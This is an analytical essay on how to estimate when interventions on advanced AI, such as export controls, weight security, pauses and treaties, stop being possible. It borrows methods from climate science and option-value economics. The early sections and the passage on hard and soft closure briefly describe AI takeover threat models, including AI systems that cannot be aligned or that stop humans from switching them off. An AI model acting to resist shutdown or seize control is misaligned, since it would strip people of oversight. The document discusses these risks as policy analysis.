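# Points of no return for interventions on advanced AI: how to estimate when an option closes

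## What "point of no return" means for an intervention

Governments and companies can restrain or steer the development of advanced artificial intelligence in several ways, some of which work only if they start early. A government can block exports of AI chips, but this works only while the buyer cannot get enough of them elsewhere. A company can secure the files that hold its models, but this does little once thieves have a copy. Developers can pause the training of more powerful models, and states can agree to limit training and check on one another, but both get harder as hardware and know-how spread. The point of no return for any such measure is the latest time at which it can start and still reach a stated goal with a stated probability. People who misjudge that time may act after the option has gone, or accept real drawbacks by rushing to meet a deadline that never existed.

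In writing on AI risk, the phrase "point of no return" owes much to a short post by Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. Kokotajlo, who later led the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, thought that people planning their careers should focus on the day when those working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it much. That day could come years before AI systems seize political control, so someone who plans to be useful just before the takeover may be too late.

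Kokotajlo gave three examples:

- A company has built a superhuman AI agent and still keeps it contained. Nobody knows how to make it pursue what people intend, competitors are about to build their own, and there is no time left to convince them of the danger. The actual conquest might take years, but the outcome is already settled.
- Weak, narrow AI systems have spread through the economy. Their abilities improve faster than the methods for making them safe, and they earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow down.
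- AI is still unimpressive except at persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. In a variant, the people worried about AI are the ones whose judgment or cohesion has gone.

He also quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who had made the same point about existential risk in general, using climate change as an example of effects that arrive long after their cause. Ord advised focusing on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than the time of the event.

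However, each example rules out different interventions and leaves others available. When commercial interests block a slowdown, a purely technical safety method could still work if someone found it in time. When persuasion tools have ruined public debate, a company could still secure its own computers, because that doesn't require public consent. This makes it hard to say what the single "day" in the definition refers to.

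A commenter under Kokotajlo's post made this objection with a falling ball. A ball of one kilogram accelerates towards the ground at 9.8 metres per second squared. When does it become too late to stop it? The question has no answer until someone says what there is to stop it with. Suppose the only tool is a net that holds if the ball's momentum (its mass times its speed) is below some limit X. The ball gains 9.8 units of momentum every second, so the net becomes useless X/9.8 seconds after release. (The comment calls X a force, but the division only yields seconds if X is a momentum.)

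A ball dropped from 100 metres lands after about four and a half seconds, ignoring air resistance. A net that can catch a ball moving at up to 19.6 metres per second is useless after two seconds, and a net with a limit of 39.2 metres per second is useless after four. The same fall therefore has a different point of no return for each net. The commenter added that it would be odd to look up "the" point of no return first and use it to decide how strong a net to buy, because that point depends on the net.

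Kokotajlo accepted this, and said he had always meant the date relative to a "we" with some amount of influence today. The commenter still objected that the last day for preventing an AI takeover depends on which alternative histories one is willing to consider, whereas the takeover itself would be a physical event that a historian could date. Another participant argued that if "could" covers everything physically possible, there is hardly a point of no return, since somebody could always type out the source code of a friendly superintelligence.

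The objection seems right, but most of it can be met by specifying the intervention, the goal and the acceptable probability of success. "How late can this start?" is then an ordinary forecasting question. It may be hard, and forecasters may still disagree about what governments would realistically do, but they will at least be disagreeing about the same thing. The drawback is that the general question of whether it is "too late" for AI no longer has a single answer, because export controls and a treaty have different deadlines, and each deadline changes with the goal.

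Some writers still use a single date. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines the point of no return as the moment when humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. This could happen because the AI could eliminate them immediately, or because AI controlled so much of government and the economy that people could no longer coordinate a change of course. He gives a 25% chance that this comes less than three years after AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, 50% for less than ten years and 75% for less than fifty, and describes the numbers as hand-wavy. Such a date is useful as an outer limit, by which every safeguard has failed, but someone who took it as the deadline for a particular policy could easily be a decade late.

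### Hard and soft closure

An intervention can become unavailable because it would no longer work or because nobody able to carry it out is willing to. Gabriel Alfour made a similar distinction in a 2025 LessWrong essay, *AI Timelines and Points of no return*. His hard point of no return comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to stop humanity from switching them off. His soft one comes when people will not want to switch them off, for instance because the systems have become too entangled with the economy, the military or people's romantic lives. Alfour expects the soft point to come first and thinks it is about as irrecoverable.

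Alfour drew this distinction for switching AI off, but it applies to any single intervention. Hard closure means the intervention can no longer work at any price. If a developer publishes a model's files and thousands of people download them, no amount of money will make that model secret again. Soft closure means the intervention could still work, but its cost or a lack of political will rules it out for now.

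One reader objected to Alfour's "for now". Geopolitical will is absent today but might appear and then vanish again, so the reader asked in what sense this was a point of no return. A Chinese leader might decide that superintelligence has to be stopped and align the state behind that policy. Or mass unemployment might lead voters to elect opponents of AI, although four years between elections is a very long time given how fast AI is moving. Alfour conceded that he had put the point badly. He meant a condition in which "everything is so captive" that no independent will to govern remains, rather than a moment when nobody happens to want regulation.

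Those are different conditions, and the word "soft" fits only the one in which will can recover. In his reply, Alfour describes something closer to lock-in, a state of affairs that sustains itself and becomes steadily harder to leave. Calling something locked in requires evidence of the mechanism that sustains it (who depends on the systems, and how that dependence blocks a reversal). A parliament's lack of interest this year is weak evidence of such a mechanism. An example from the discussion of Alfour's essay is also weak evidence. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, then brought it back for paying customers because the public liked it. Users' attachment did undo that withdrawal, but it only had to overcome one company's product decision.

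Political will is also hard to judge from outside. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo and his co-authors called in July 2026 for a deal between the major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, though they knew that Congress was gridlocked and the geopolitical situation was difficult. Kokotajlo had warned in 2020 that political opposition might close this option, but he evidently did not think that it had. He judged the deal worth trying, which leaves open how likely it is.

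One way to separate the two kinds of closure is to assume the political will exists and ask what would happen next. In the same Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander supposes that the United States decides today that it wants a pause in AI development and approaches China. He gives a 15% chance that the talks end in a well-designed pause that satisfies both countries and most of the AI safety community. He notes that Chinese leaders have voiced worries about AI and that a country behind in the race gains from delay. But he also cites China's poor reputation as a negotiating partner and expects the Trump administration to bungle the talks. Whether a 15% chance makes the option "open" depends on the threshold, since it would meet a threshold of one in ten but not one of even odds. The estimate also doesn't show that the option is closing. The chance may have been lower five years ago, when fewer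 people in either government took the subject seriously.

Soft closure can still do permanent damage. If the will to act disappears for six years, and the intervention would have stopped working after four, the will returns too late. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss a lack of will on the grounds that moods change, because the will has to return before a physical change makes the intervention ineffective.

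### Two cases that look like closure

An intervention can keep working in the narrow sense but no longer help. In Kokotajlo's example, a superhuman agent stays contained, but this makes no difference because other developers are about to release systems of their own. Similarly, export controls might stop every shipment while the target country builds what it needs at home. A pause can also become unnecessary because someone solves the safety problem it was meant to buy time for. An estimate will miss these cases if it defines the goal as fewer chips crossing the border. The goal has to be the outcome people care about, such as delaying a rival's most capable model by two years.

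In the other case, influence fades slowly. Near the end of his post, Kokotajlo allowed that this might happen over several years and might have begun long ago. His critic thought this case should be central rather than an afterthought. The critic wrote that some influence was lost when OpenAI was founded, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the problem. Kokotajlo replied that he measured loss against the influence people have now, so earlier losses do not count.

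With a fade, the closing date depends on the lowest chance of success someone will accept. Suppose talks on an agreement have a 40% chance of success if they start this year, 35% next year and 30% the year after. A government that wants at least 35% has until next year, and one that will accept 30% has a year longer. Neither date marks a sudden change in those chances. It is therefore better for a forecaster to report the yearly loss of five percentage points than a deadline, and a campaigner who announces a deadline anyway risks the second kind of error. A date is justified for a true cliff, where the chance drops from 40% to almost nothing within months.

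### Closing variable, threshold and lead time

To estimate the point of no return for a real intervention, a forecaster needs to know what is growing, how much of it is too much, and how long the intervention takes to work. Doing this for AI requires defining some terms.

Developers train a model by running a vast number of calculations over text, images or practice tasks. Each round slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, which are called weights. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training. Running a trained model to answer a question or carry out a job is called inference. A pause in training does not stop inference, so existing models could keep working during the pause, including on AI research.

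Compute is the computing power used for training and inference. Researchers often count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. They count hardware in H100-equivalents, which express a mixed stock of chips as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. The H100 is a data-centre chip from 2022 that can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s about a month at 40% of their top speed. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. If it halves the requirement in a year, a stock of chips that was half the size needed for some dangerous model becomes large enough without any new chips.

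The closing variable is the quantity whose growth eventually makes the intervention infeasible. For a verified agreement to limit training, this could be the number of chips that inspectors cannot account for. The threshold is the level at which the intervention fails, in this case enough untracked chips for a secret training run that would defeat the agreement. Algorithmic progress lowers the threshold while chip production raises the closing variable, so a forecast that treats either as constant will put the date too late.

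Securing a model's weights reaches the point of no return once a single copy is stolen. But this applies only to that model. The next model has new weights, so its developer gets another chance to protect them.

Lead time is the delay between deciding on an intervention and its taking effect, such as the months or years it takes to pass a law, negotiate inspections or rebuild a data centre's defences. In the falling-ball example, if two people need a second and a half to stretch the stronger net, they have to decide within two and a half seconds of the drop, not four. Climate scientists have turned this subtraction into a formula for a latest starting date. For AI, some of the inputs are much more reliable than others. Analysts can estimate chip stocks from sales and production, and lead times roughly from past laws and treaties, but the threshold usually depends on a judgment about what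 a given amount of compute will make possible, and an error in that judgment can move the date by years.

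## Calculating the latest starting date: the method climate scientists use

Climate scientists have precisely defined a point of no return for action and developed a way to calculate it. They want to know how long governments can wait before cutting carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions and still keep global warming below a chosen limit. The limits come from the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which states agreed to hold warming to 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures and to aim for 1.5 °C.

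The older tool is the carbon budget, the total amount of CO2 that people can still emit before warming passes the limit. Dividing the budget by current annual emissions gives the number of years until it runs out if emissions stay level. Cuts could wait that long only if emissions could then stop overnight. Because cuts take decades, and emissions during those decades also use up the budget, the latest starting date depends on how fast emissions fall.

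In *On determining the point of no return in climate change*, van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues (2017) choose a safe region (such as less than 2 °C of warming), a probability of being inside it, and a set of emission cuts that they consider possible. They define the point of no return as the first year in which even the most drastic of these cuts fails. In one version of the definition, a cut fails if the climate is outside the safe region in 2100. In the other, it fails if the climate stays outside for longer than a tolerated number of years, such as twenty.

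The paper by Van Zalinge and colleagues also shows how much the lead time matters. They first assumed that governments could directly control the concentration of CO2 in the air, and found points of no return around 2050. When they assumed, more realistically, that governments control only emissions, the dates moved about 30 years earlier, to between 2022 and 2029. CO2 stays in the air for a long time, so its concentration keeps rising for years after emissions begin to fall. They warned readers not to attach much importance to the exact years, because their climate model was highly idealised.

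### The calculation step by step

*The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, 2018) is a follow-up by three of the same researchers and an economist, using better climate data. It begins by fixing a limit on warming in 2100, a probability of staying below that limit, and a speed of mitigation. The default probability is 67%, which means accepting a one-in-three chance of exceeding the limit.

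The speed of mitigation enters through a formula for emissions in year t:

E(t) = E₀ · e^(0.01t) · (1 − a(t)) · (1 − m(t)) − N(t)

E₀ is the level of fossil emissions in 2015, and the exponential term makes them grow by 1% a year if nobody acts. The share of energy from non-fossil sources is m(t). It stays at 14% until the starting year and then rises by a fixed number of percentage points every year until it reaches 100%. The share of the remaining fossil emissions that power stations and factories capture and store is a(t), which starts from zero and rises at the same pace as m(t). N(t) is the CO2 that people remove from the air, and is zero in the main calculations.

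In the "moderate" scenario, the non-fossil share rises by two percentage points a year, so emissions reach zero 43 years after the start. In the "fast" scenario, it rises by five percentage points a year and emissions reach zero after 17 years. An "extreme" scenario, in which all emissions stop at once, is the physical limit.

The researchers next simulated many futures for each starting year, using a small climate model they built to convert emissions into CO2 concentrations and concentrations into temperatures. They fitted it to CMIP5, a coordinated set of simulations by climate-modelling groups, and added random disturbances so that the spread of its results matches the spread among the CMIP5 models. Running it thousands of times on the same emissions gives thousands of different temperatures for 2100. The fraction below the limit is the probability of success for that starting year.

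Finally, they move the starting year later until this probability drops below the chosen level. If cuts begin in 2025, total emissions from 2015 onwards come to 183 billion tonnes of carbon in the fast scenario and 335 billion in the moderate one. The budget at 67% is 198 billion tonnes for 1.5 °C and 424 billion for 2 °C. Starting in 2025 would therefore meet both limits with fast cuts, but only the 2 °C limit with moderate ones.

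### The dates and what moves them

These are the latest starting years that Aengenheyster and colleagues found for a 67% chance of success. "Removal" means people also take large amounts of CO2 out of the air later in the century.

| Speed of mitigation | 1.5 °C | 1.5 °C with removal | 2 °C | 2 °C with removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (two points a year) | 2018 | 2026 | 2035 | 2042 |
| Fast (five points a year) | 2027 | 2036 | 2045 | 2052 |
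| Extreme (immediate stop) | 2034 | 2042 | 2051 | 2058 |

The tolerated risk matters about as much as the speed of the cuts. For 2 °C with moderate cuts and no carbon removal, the latest starting date is 2040 for a 50% chance, 2035 for 67%, 2026 for 90% and 2022 for 95%. For 1.5 °C with moderate cuts, no starting date gives a 90% chance. The model gives 2038 for 2 °C when it is run without random disturbances, which amounts to using a single best guess about the climate. A government that wanted a 90% chance and relied on that date would start twelve years too late.

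Small changes in how the goal is defined can move the latest starting date more than errors in the physics do. Measuring warming from the eighteenth century, when the world was slightly cooler than in the late nineteenth, adds 0.13 °C to the warming so far. For a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C with moderate emissions cuts, that moves the latest starting date from 2022 to 2016. A 10% error in one of the climate model's more sensitive parameters moves it by three or four years.

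The "moderate" scenario is more optimistic than its name suggests. The non-fossil share of energy rose by less than half a percentage point from 2005 to 2015, and the scenario requires it to rise more than forty times as fast. In Utrecht University's *Deadline for climate action* (2018), Rick van der Ploeg, the economist who co-wrote the paper, called this a large change from current rates.

In the table, removal delays the latest starting date by seven to nine years, but it has to grow towards 4.2 billion tonnes of carbon a year, or about 15 billion tonnes of CO2. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* puts current removal by new technologies, excluding forest planting, at less than 30 minutes of the world's fossil emissions. That is about two million tonnes of CO2, so the later dates rely on the industry growing to several thousand times its present size.

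### How the dates look in late 2026

For 1.5 °C, the latest starting date was 2018 for moderate emissions cuts. It is this year for moderate cuts with carbon removal, and 2027 for fast cuts. For 2 °C with moderate cuts, governments still have about nine years to start if they accept a 67% chance of meeting the target, but the latest starting date for a 90% chance has arrived.

Emissions have grown more slowly than the calculation assumed. According to the Global Carbon Project, total CO2 emissions rose an average of 0.3% a year over the past decade, though they will reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026. The central projection in Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) is that fossil emissions will fall 0.4% this year, with a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Much of the projected drop comes from an oil shock caused by the Iran conflict.

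The Global Carbon Project now puts the remaining budget for 1.5 °C at 150 billion tonnes of CO2, less than four years of current emissions. On that figure, even an immediate worldwide stop would come too late after about 2030. The 2018 calculation allowed until 2034 for a 67% chance and 2038 for even odds, and slower growth should have made those dates later. The gap is partly due to different goals, since the 2018 calculation considers only the temperature in 2100 and ignores a temporary excess before then. Aengenheyster and colleagues had warned that their dates might be a little too optimistic for this reason, and because they treated gases other than CO2 crudely.

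Temperature measurements give a similar date. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) estimates that human activity had warmed the world by 1.37 °C by 2025. At the recent rate of 0.27 °C per decade, warming would reach 1.5 °C around 2030.

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) no longer considers it realistic to stay below 1.5 °C throughout. Anderson (2026) reports in *World Has No Realistic Path to Meet 1.5ºC Warming Target, UN Declares* that the agency found only one path that stays within the budget, and it requires global CO2 emissions to fall to zero by 2031. The fast scenario of 2018 would not reach zero until the 2040s. Nothing physical prevents emissions from stopping by 2031, so the option is in soft closure for now, but this becomes hard closure within a few years.

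UNEP's scientists think the world could still meet a weaker goal, in which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C around the middle of the century and returns to 1.5 °C by 2100. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP: Opportunity has 'been lost'* (2026), this requires cutting emissions by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, and removing more CO2. Countries' current pledges would cut emissions by 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035. Never exceeding 1.5 °C and being at 1.5 °C in 2100 therefore have different points of no return, and headlines that the world has missed the target refer only to the first.

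Missing the latest starting date doesn't make later action pointless. The climate scientist Andrew Weaver told Fortune (2026) that 1.5 °C is not "some magical climate cliff", and that every tenth of a degree avoided means less damage. UNEP estimates that every five years of delay adds at least a tenth of a degree to peak warming, so the loss is gradual. Henk Dijkstra, a co-author of the 2018 paper, nevertheless hoped that "having a deadline" would create urgency among politicians, though some critics distrust this use of deadlines.

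### The general rule

Nothing in the definition is specific to the climate. For any intervention, let p be the lowest acceptable probability of success. The latest start, t*, is

t* = max { t : P(success | start at t) ≥ p }

This is the latest starting date t that gives a probability of success of at least p. Aengenheyster and colleagues use the first year that fails instead of the last that works, which changes the result by at most one year. If no date meets the condition, as with moderate cuts and a 90% chance of staying below 1.5 °C, the intervention is already too late or was never good enough. The rule gives the last acceptable date, which need not be the best one, since waiting has drawbacks but can also bring useful information.

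In the simplest case, we know the date C when the option closes and the lead time L the intervention needs before it takes effect. The intervention succeeds if it takes effect before C, so the latest start is C − L. For example, if an option closes at the start of 2034 and the intervention takes two years to set up, someone has to begin by the start of 2032.

Usually nobody knows the closing date. Suppose two analysts both give 2034 as their median, meaning that they think the option is as likely to close before that date as after it. The first is fairly confident, and sees a 20% chance that it closes before 2033 and a 10% chance that it closes before 2032. The second is much less sure, and puts 20% on closure before 2030 and 10% on closure before 2028. These numbers are invented, and all dates refer to the start of the year. With a lead time of two years, the latest starts are:

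| Required chance of success | Confident analyst | Unsure analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2032 | 2032 |
| 80% | 2031 | 2028 |
| 90% | 2030 | 2026 |

For an 80% chance of success, the intervention must be in place by the date at which there is a 20% chance that the option has already closed. For the unsure analyst this is 2030, so the work has to start in 2028, four years earlier than the median suggests. For a 90% chance, the latest starting date has already passed, even though the analyst's median closing date is more than seven years away. In general, t* = q(1 − p) − L, where q(x) is the date by which the option has closed with probability x. When the desired chance of success is high, the latest starting date therefore depends on the early tail of the forecast and hardly at all on the median.

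Not knowing when an option closes is therefore a poor reason to wait. If the median stays the same, more uncertainty makes the latest starting date earlier for anyone who wants better than even odds of success. It makes the date later for someone who would accept much worse odds, because a wider spread also includes futures in which the option stays open for a long time.

An uncertain lead time has a similar effect. Suppose the option is certain to close at the start of 2034, and a law has a 70% chance of taking one year to pass and a 30% chance of taking six. Starting in mid-2031, based on the average of two and a half years, gives only a 70% chance of success, because the law passes in time only if it takes one year. To reach 80%, the government has to allow for the slow case and begin by the start of 2028.

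### What the method needs, and what AI lacks

Aengenheyster and colleagues tested the small model used in the climate calculation against large climate models under four very different emission scenarios. It reproduced both the average warming and the spread well, with some trouble at very high emissions. Warming depends almost entirely on the total amount of CO2 emitted, regardless of timing, so scientists can turn a temperature limit into a CO2 budget.

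AI has no tested model of this kind. Nobody has established how the number of untracked chips affects the chance that a treaty fails, or how the starting year of export controls affects a rival's progress. If an analyst writes a simulation and runs it ten thousand times, the spread of the results will only reflect the guesses that went into it. The analyst has no equivalent of CMIP5 to compare the simulation with, and few past cases to test it on.

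The second requirement is that the closing variable is measured. Forster and colleagues use more than 40 global datasets to track the climate, but warn that funding decisions and geopolitics threaten some of them. For AI, the total stock of chips is measured, at least roughly, but somebody is trying to hide several of the quantities that matter most. Any country can measure CO2 because it mixes through the atmosphere, whereas a government that breaks an agreement will conceal its chips, and a company may not notice that a thief has copied its model's weights.

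Analysts in both fields have to judge how quickly governments will act. The climate researchers therefore published a separate latest starting date for each speed, and AI policy analysts can do the same for different lead times.

Analysts of AI have to rely on personal estimates of the closing date. Scott Alexander, for example, gives a 25% chance that it falls within three years of AI being able to do most knowledge-work jobs, and a 50% chance that it falls within ten. A safeguard that should have a 75% chance of working in time therefore has to be ready within three years of that milestone, rather than ten. If it takes two years to build, work has to start within one year of the milestone. If Alexander had put the 25% mark at five years instead of three, a small change for such a rough estimate, work could start up to three years after the milestone.

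## What it is worth to keep an option open

A government that knows the latest starting date for an intervention still has to decide whether to wait. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when waiting is worthwhile, first for developing wild land and recently for AI.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a decision-maker who can develop a natural area now or later. Flooding a valley is permanent, but preserving it this year leaves open the option to flood it next year. If the decision-maker will learn more about the valley's value in the meantime, preserving it has an advantage that comparing average costs and benefits leaves out. Claude Henry independently reached the same conclusion, also in 1974, and called it the irreversibility effect.

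Suppose a government has to decide whether to allow a new technology. Developing it now would bring a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second period, it would bring a further benefit of 50 if the technology turns out to be safe, which has a probability of 80%, or a loss of 100 if it turns out to be harmful. The expected value for the second period is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20. If nobody can undo the development, the expected value of developing now is 10 + 20 = 30.

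A government that waits gives up the first period's 10 and decides in the second period. If it has learned nothing by then, developing is still worth 20 on average. If it has learned the outcome, it develops only a safe technology, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40. The government should therefore wait if it will learn the outcome by waiting, and develop now if it won't.

Irreversibility doesn't always favour waiting, as Arrow and Fisher acknowledged. If the benefit in the first period were 25 instead of 10, developing now would be worth 45, and the government should go ahead even though it would learn whether the technology was safe if it waited.

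### Two measures of an option's value

Quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open when new information will arrive before the decision. In the example, waiting is worth 40 with learning and 20 without it, so the quasi-option value is 20. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) explains it as a correction for decision-makers who forget that they will learn. A government that forgets this compares 20 for waiting with 30 for developing, and develops. If developing carried a charge of 20, the government would compare 20 with 10 and correctly wait.

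Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck (1994) developed a different measure for business investment, based on financial options. It is the best a firm can do if it can wait and learn, minus the best it can do if it must invest now or never. In the example, this is 40 − 30 = 10. Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?* that the earlier measure is the value of learning for someone who waits, while Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of waiting for someone who will learn.

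A government that confuses the two might compare the quasi-option value of 20 with the 30 from developing now, and wrongly develop. Traeger shows that it also has to count the value of being able to develop later even without new information, which is another 20 because never developing yields nothing. The total of 40 exceeds 30, so the government should wait. The difference of 10 is the Dixit–Pindyck value, the most the government should pay for the chance to wait.

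### When expecting to learn does not favour caution

The irreversibility effect is guaranteed only for some kinds of decision. Epstein (1980) proved in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* that it holds when the choice is all or nothing. Information can help only someone who still has a choice, so the prospect of better information never makes an irrevocable step more attractive relative to waiting. He also proved it for a planner deciding how much farmland to pave over for highways.

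For other decisions about amounts, the effect can go either way. In one of Epstein's models, a person divides wealth between spending now and saving, and will learn something about future investment returns before deciding how much to keep invested. The prospect of better information has two opposing effects. It encourages saving, because spending is irreversible, but it also makes the future easier to manage, so the person can worry less and spend more today. The stronger effect depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Better information increases saving if the measure is below 1, reduces it if the measure is above 1, and makes no difference at exactly 1.

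Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a case closer to technology policy, in which consuming a good may cause damage later. They found that expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's "prudence" (their tendency to save when the future is uncertain) is more than twice their aversion to risk. For the type of preferences in Epstein's savings model, this condition gives the same threshold of 1.

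Economists disagree about how much these exceptions matter. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the effect holds much more widely than Epstein's examples suggest and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007) also reports that the effect holds widely, but fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

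For AI, how the prospect of learning more should affect a decision depends on whether the decision is all or nothing. Publishing a model's weights is nearly all or nothing, so the prospect of learning more about the model's dangers is a reason to withhold the weights. But how much compute to allow in this year's training runs is a matter of degree. If regulators expect safety research to improve a lot by next year, they might reasonably allow somewhat more compute now, because developers will be better able to handle the consequences.

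### What the ability to stop is worth

So far, the government has had to choose between developing the technology irrevocably and waiting. Suppose it can also develop the technology and stop if harm appears. It collects 10 in the first period, learns the outcome, and continues only if the technology is safe. This is worth 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50, more than either of the other choices. The ability to stop is therefore worth the difference between 50 and the value of the better of those two.

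| What else the government can do | Best choice without a way to stop | Its value | Worth paying for a way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now or never | Develop | 30 | 20 |
| Wait, but learn nothing | Develop now | 30 | 20 |
| Wait and learn the outcome | Wait | 40 | 10 |

The ability to stop is therefore worth twice as much to a government that cannot learn by waiting as to one that can. A government is in this position if its rivals will go ahead regardless and their progress forces it to decide now or never.

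If a way to stop works only with probability s, developing is worth 30 + 20s. At s = 0.5 this equals 40, the same as waiting and learning, so a government that can learn by waiting should pay nothing for a method that works less than half the time. At s = 0.75, the method is worth 5 to that government and 15 to one that cannot learn by waiting. Lead time also affects s. If shutting a system down takes a year and the harm arrives six months after the first warning, s is zero, even if the shutdown method is otherwise reliable.

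### Whether waiting teaches anything

Two recent economic models of AI disagree about how fast societies should adopt it, mainly because they assume different things about learning. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors will then be unable to switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. In this model, the best policy is to adopt gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage.

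In their numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back to the old one. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it improves by 3.8%, almost 60 years.

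In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's power. Delay also sacrifices little when output grows almost as fast as people discount the future, because benefits decades away then count nearly as much as benefits today. The 60-year figure is therefore sensitive to the gap between the two rates. Acemoglu and Lensman use a discount rate of 4%, and the best level of adoption in their model falls to zero as growth approaches that rate. The case with 3.8% growth is already very close to it.

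For simplicity, they also assume that people learn about harms at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They consider this reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms appear only when people use the technology.

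In the example, lab learning makes waiting worth 40. If the government can learn only from use, waiting is worth 20 and developing irrevocably is worth 30, so it should not wait. But there is also a middle course, in which a share x of the economy adopts the technology first. Gans assumes that the chance of noticing a harmful technology in time equals this share. The first period then pays 10x. A safe technology spreads to everyone and pays 50. If the technology is harmful and someone notices, only the first adopters are stuck with it, at a cost of 100x. If nobody notices, everyone adopts it and the cost is 100. The average is

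10x + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × [x × 100x + (1 − x) × 100] = 20 + 30x − 20x²

This average is highest at x = 0.75, where it is 31.25. If the first adopters could switch back, the average would be 20 + 30x, so full adoption would be best, and worth 50. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to hold something back even when learning comes only from use, though much less than in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

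Gans also found that learning by doing can make a pessimist adopt sooner. If the probability of harm is 42% instead of 20%, developing irrevocably loses 3 on average, and a government that expected to learn nothing would refuse. A government that learns from use should let about 62% of the economy adopt, for an average gain of about 3.

Environmental economists had a similar dispute in the 1980s, when critics of Arrow and Fisher pointed out that some information comes only from development. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that this strengthens the case for some development, but thought such cases were uncommon. An oil company may have to drill to learn how much oil there is, but biologists can study the medicinal value of plants without clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann reduced the dispute to two factual questions, whether development is the only way to get the information and, if so, how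 much development it takes.

The second question matters a great deal in the example. Suppose a trial with a tenth of the economy always reveals whether the technology is harmful. The trial brings in 1 in the first period and carries a 20% chance of being stuck with a loss of 10. It is then worth 1 + 40 − 2 = 39, almost as much as waiting and learning for free. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments of this kind instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman use a different model but make a similar proposal, which is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

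Neither assumption fits every kind of harm from AI. A developer can test before release whether a model gives useful help with building a weapon. It is much harder to test how students will study once they all have the model, and Gans points out that laboratories miss effects that depend on how people change their behaviour. Trials don't help much if the harm appears only at full scale, or if the first failure is a catastrophe.

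### Restraint can be irreversible too

In the example, a government that waits loses only the income from the first period. Climate economists found that restraint often has irreversible costs too. If a power company replaces a coal plant with a wind farm, it cannot get its money back if warming turns out to be milder than expected. Charles Kolstad (1996) showed that the prospect of learning is then a reason to delay emissions and also a reason to delay expensive emission cuts, and that either reason can be the stronger one. Alistair and David Ulph (1997) added that the irreversibility of emissions matters only if people might later wish they could take CO2 back out of the air. If they would only want to emit less from then on, they could still do so whatever they had emitted before.

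In the example, waiting is worse than developing now if it causes an unrecoverable loss of more than 10. A pause in AI training could cause such a loss if, for instance, a careful developer permanently lost its lead to a careless one. Someone who argues for restraint therefore has to show that an AI development is irreversible and also ask what restraint would make impossible, and for how long.

### How long a closure lasts

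The example treats harm as a single loss of 100. Suppose the loss is instead 10 a year for ten years, after which people undo the development. If they could undo it after three years, the loss would be 30, and developing now would be worth 10 + 40 − 0.2 × 30 = 44, compared with 40 for waiting and learning. The two are equal when the harm lasts five years. The value of keeping an option open therefore depends on how long it would stay closed, not only on whether it would close, and theories of lock-in differ widely about how long that is.

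W. Brian Arthur's 1980s work on increasing returns explains how a society can become stuck with a technology that much of it would not have chosen. In his model, people arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Some prefer A and others B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose each person gives their favourite 10 extra points, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds one point to it. Everyone picks their favourite while the two technologies are fewer than 10 adopters apart. Eventually, by chance, enough people who prefer one technology, say A, arrive to put it more than 10 adopters ahead. From then on, even people who prefer B choose A, and its lead keeps growing.

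Switching to B gets harder as the lead grows, but it never becomes impossible. At a lead of 30 adopters, someone would have to offer a new arrival 20 points to choose B, and at a lead of 60, 50 points. This is soft closure, and it ends when a much better technology appears or enough people agree to switch together. Gans fears something similar for AI. By the time the harms of the dominant design become clear, developers may have advanced it so far that switching to a safer one is very difficult. He mentions research on nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactors, and recommends public funding for alternative AI designs before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

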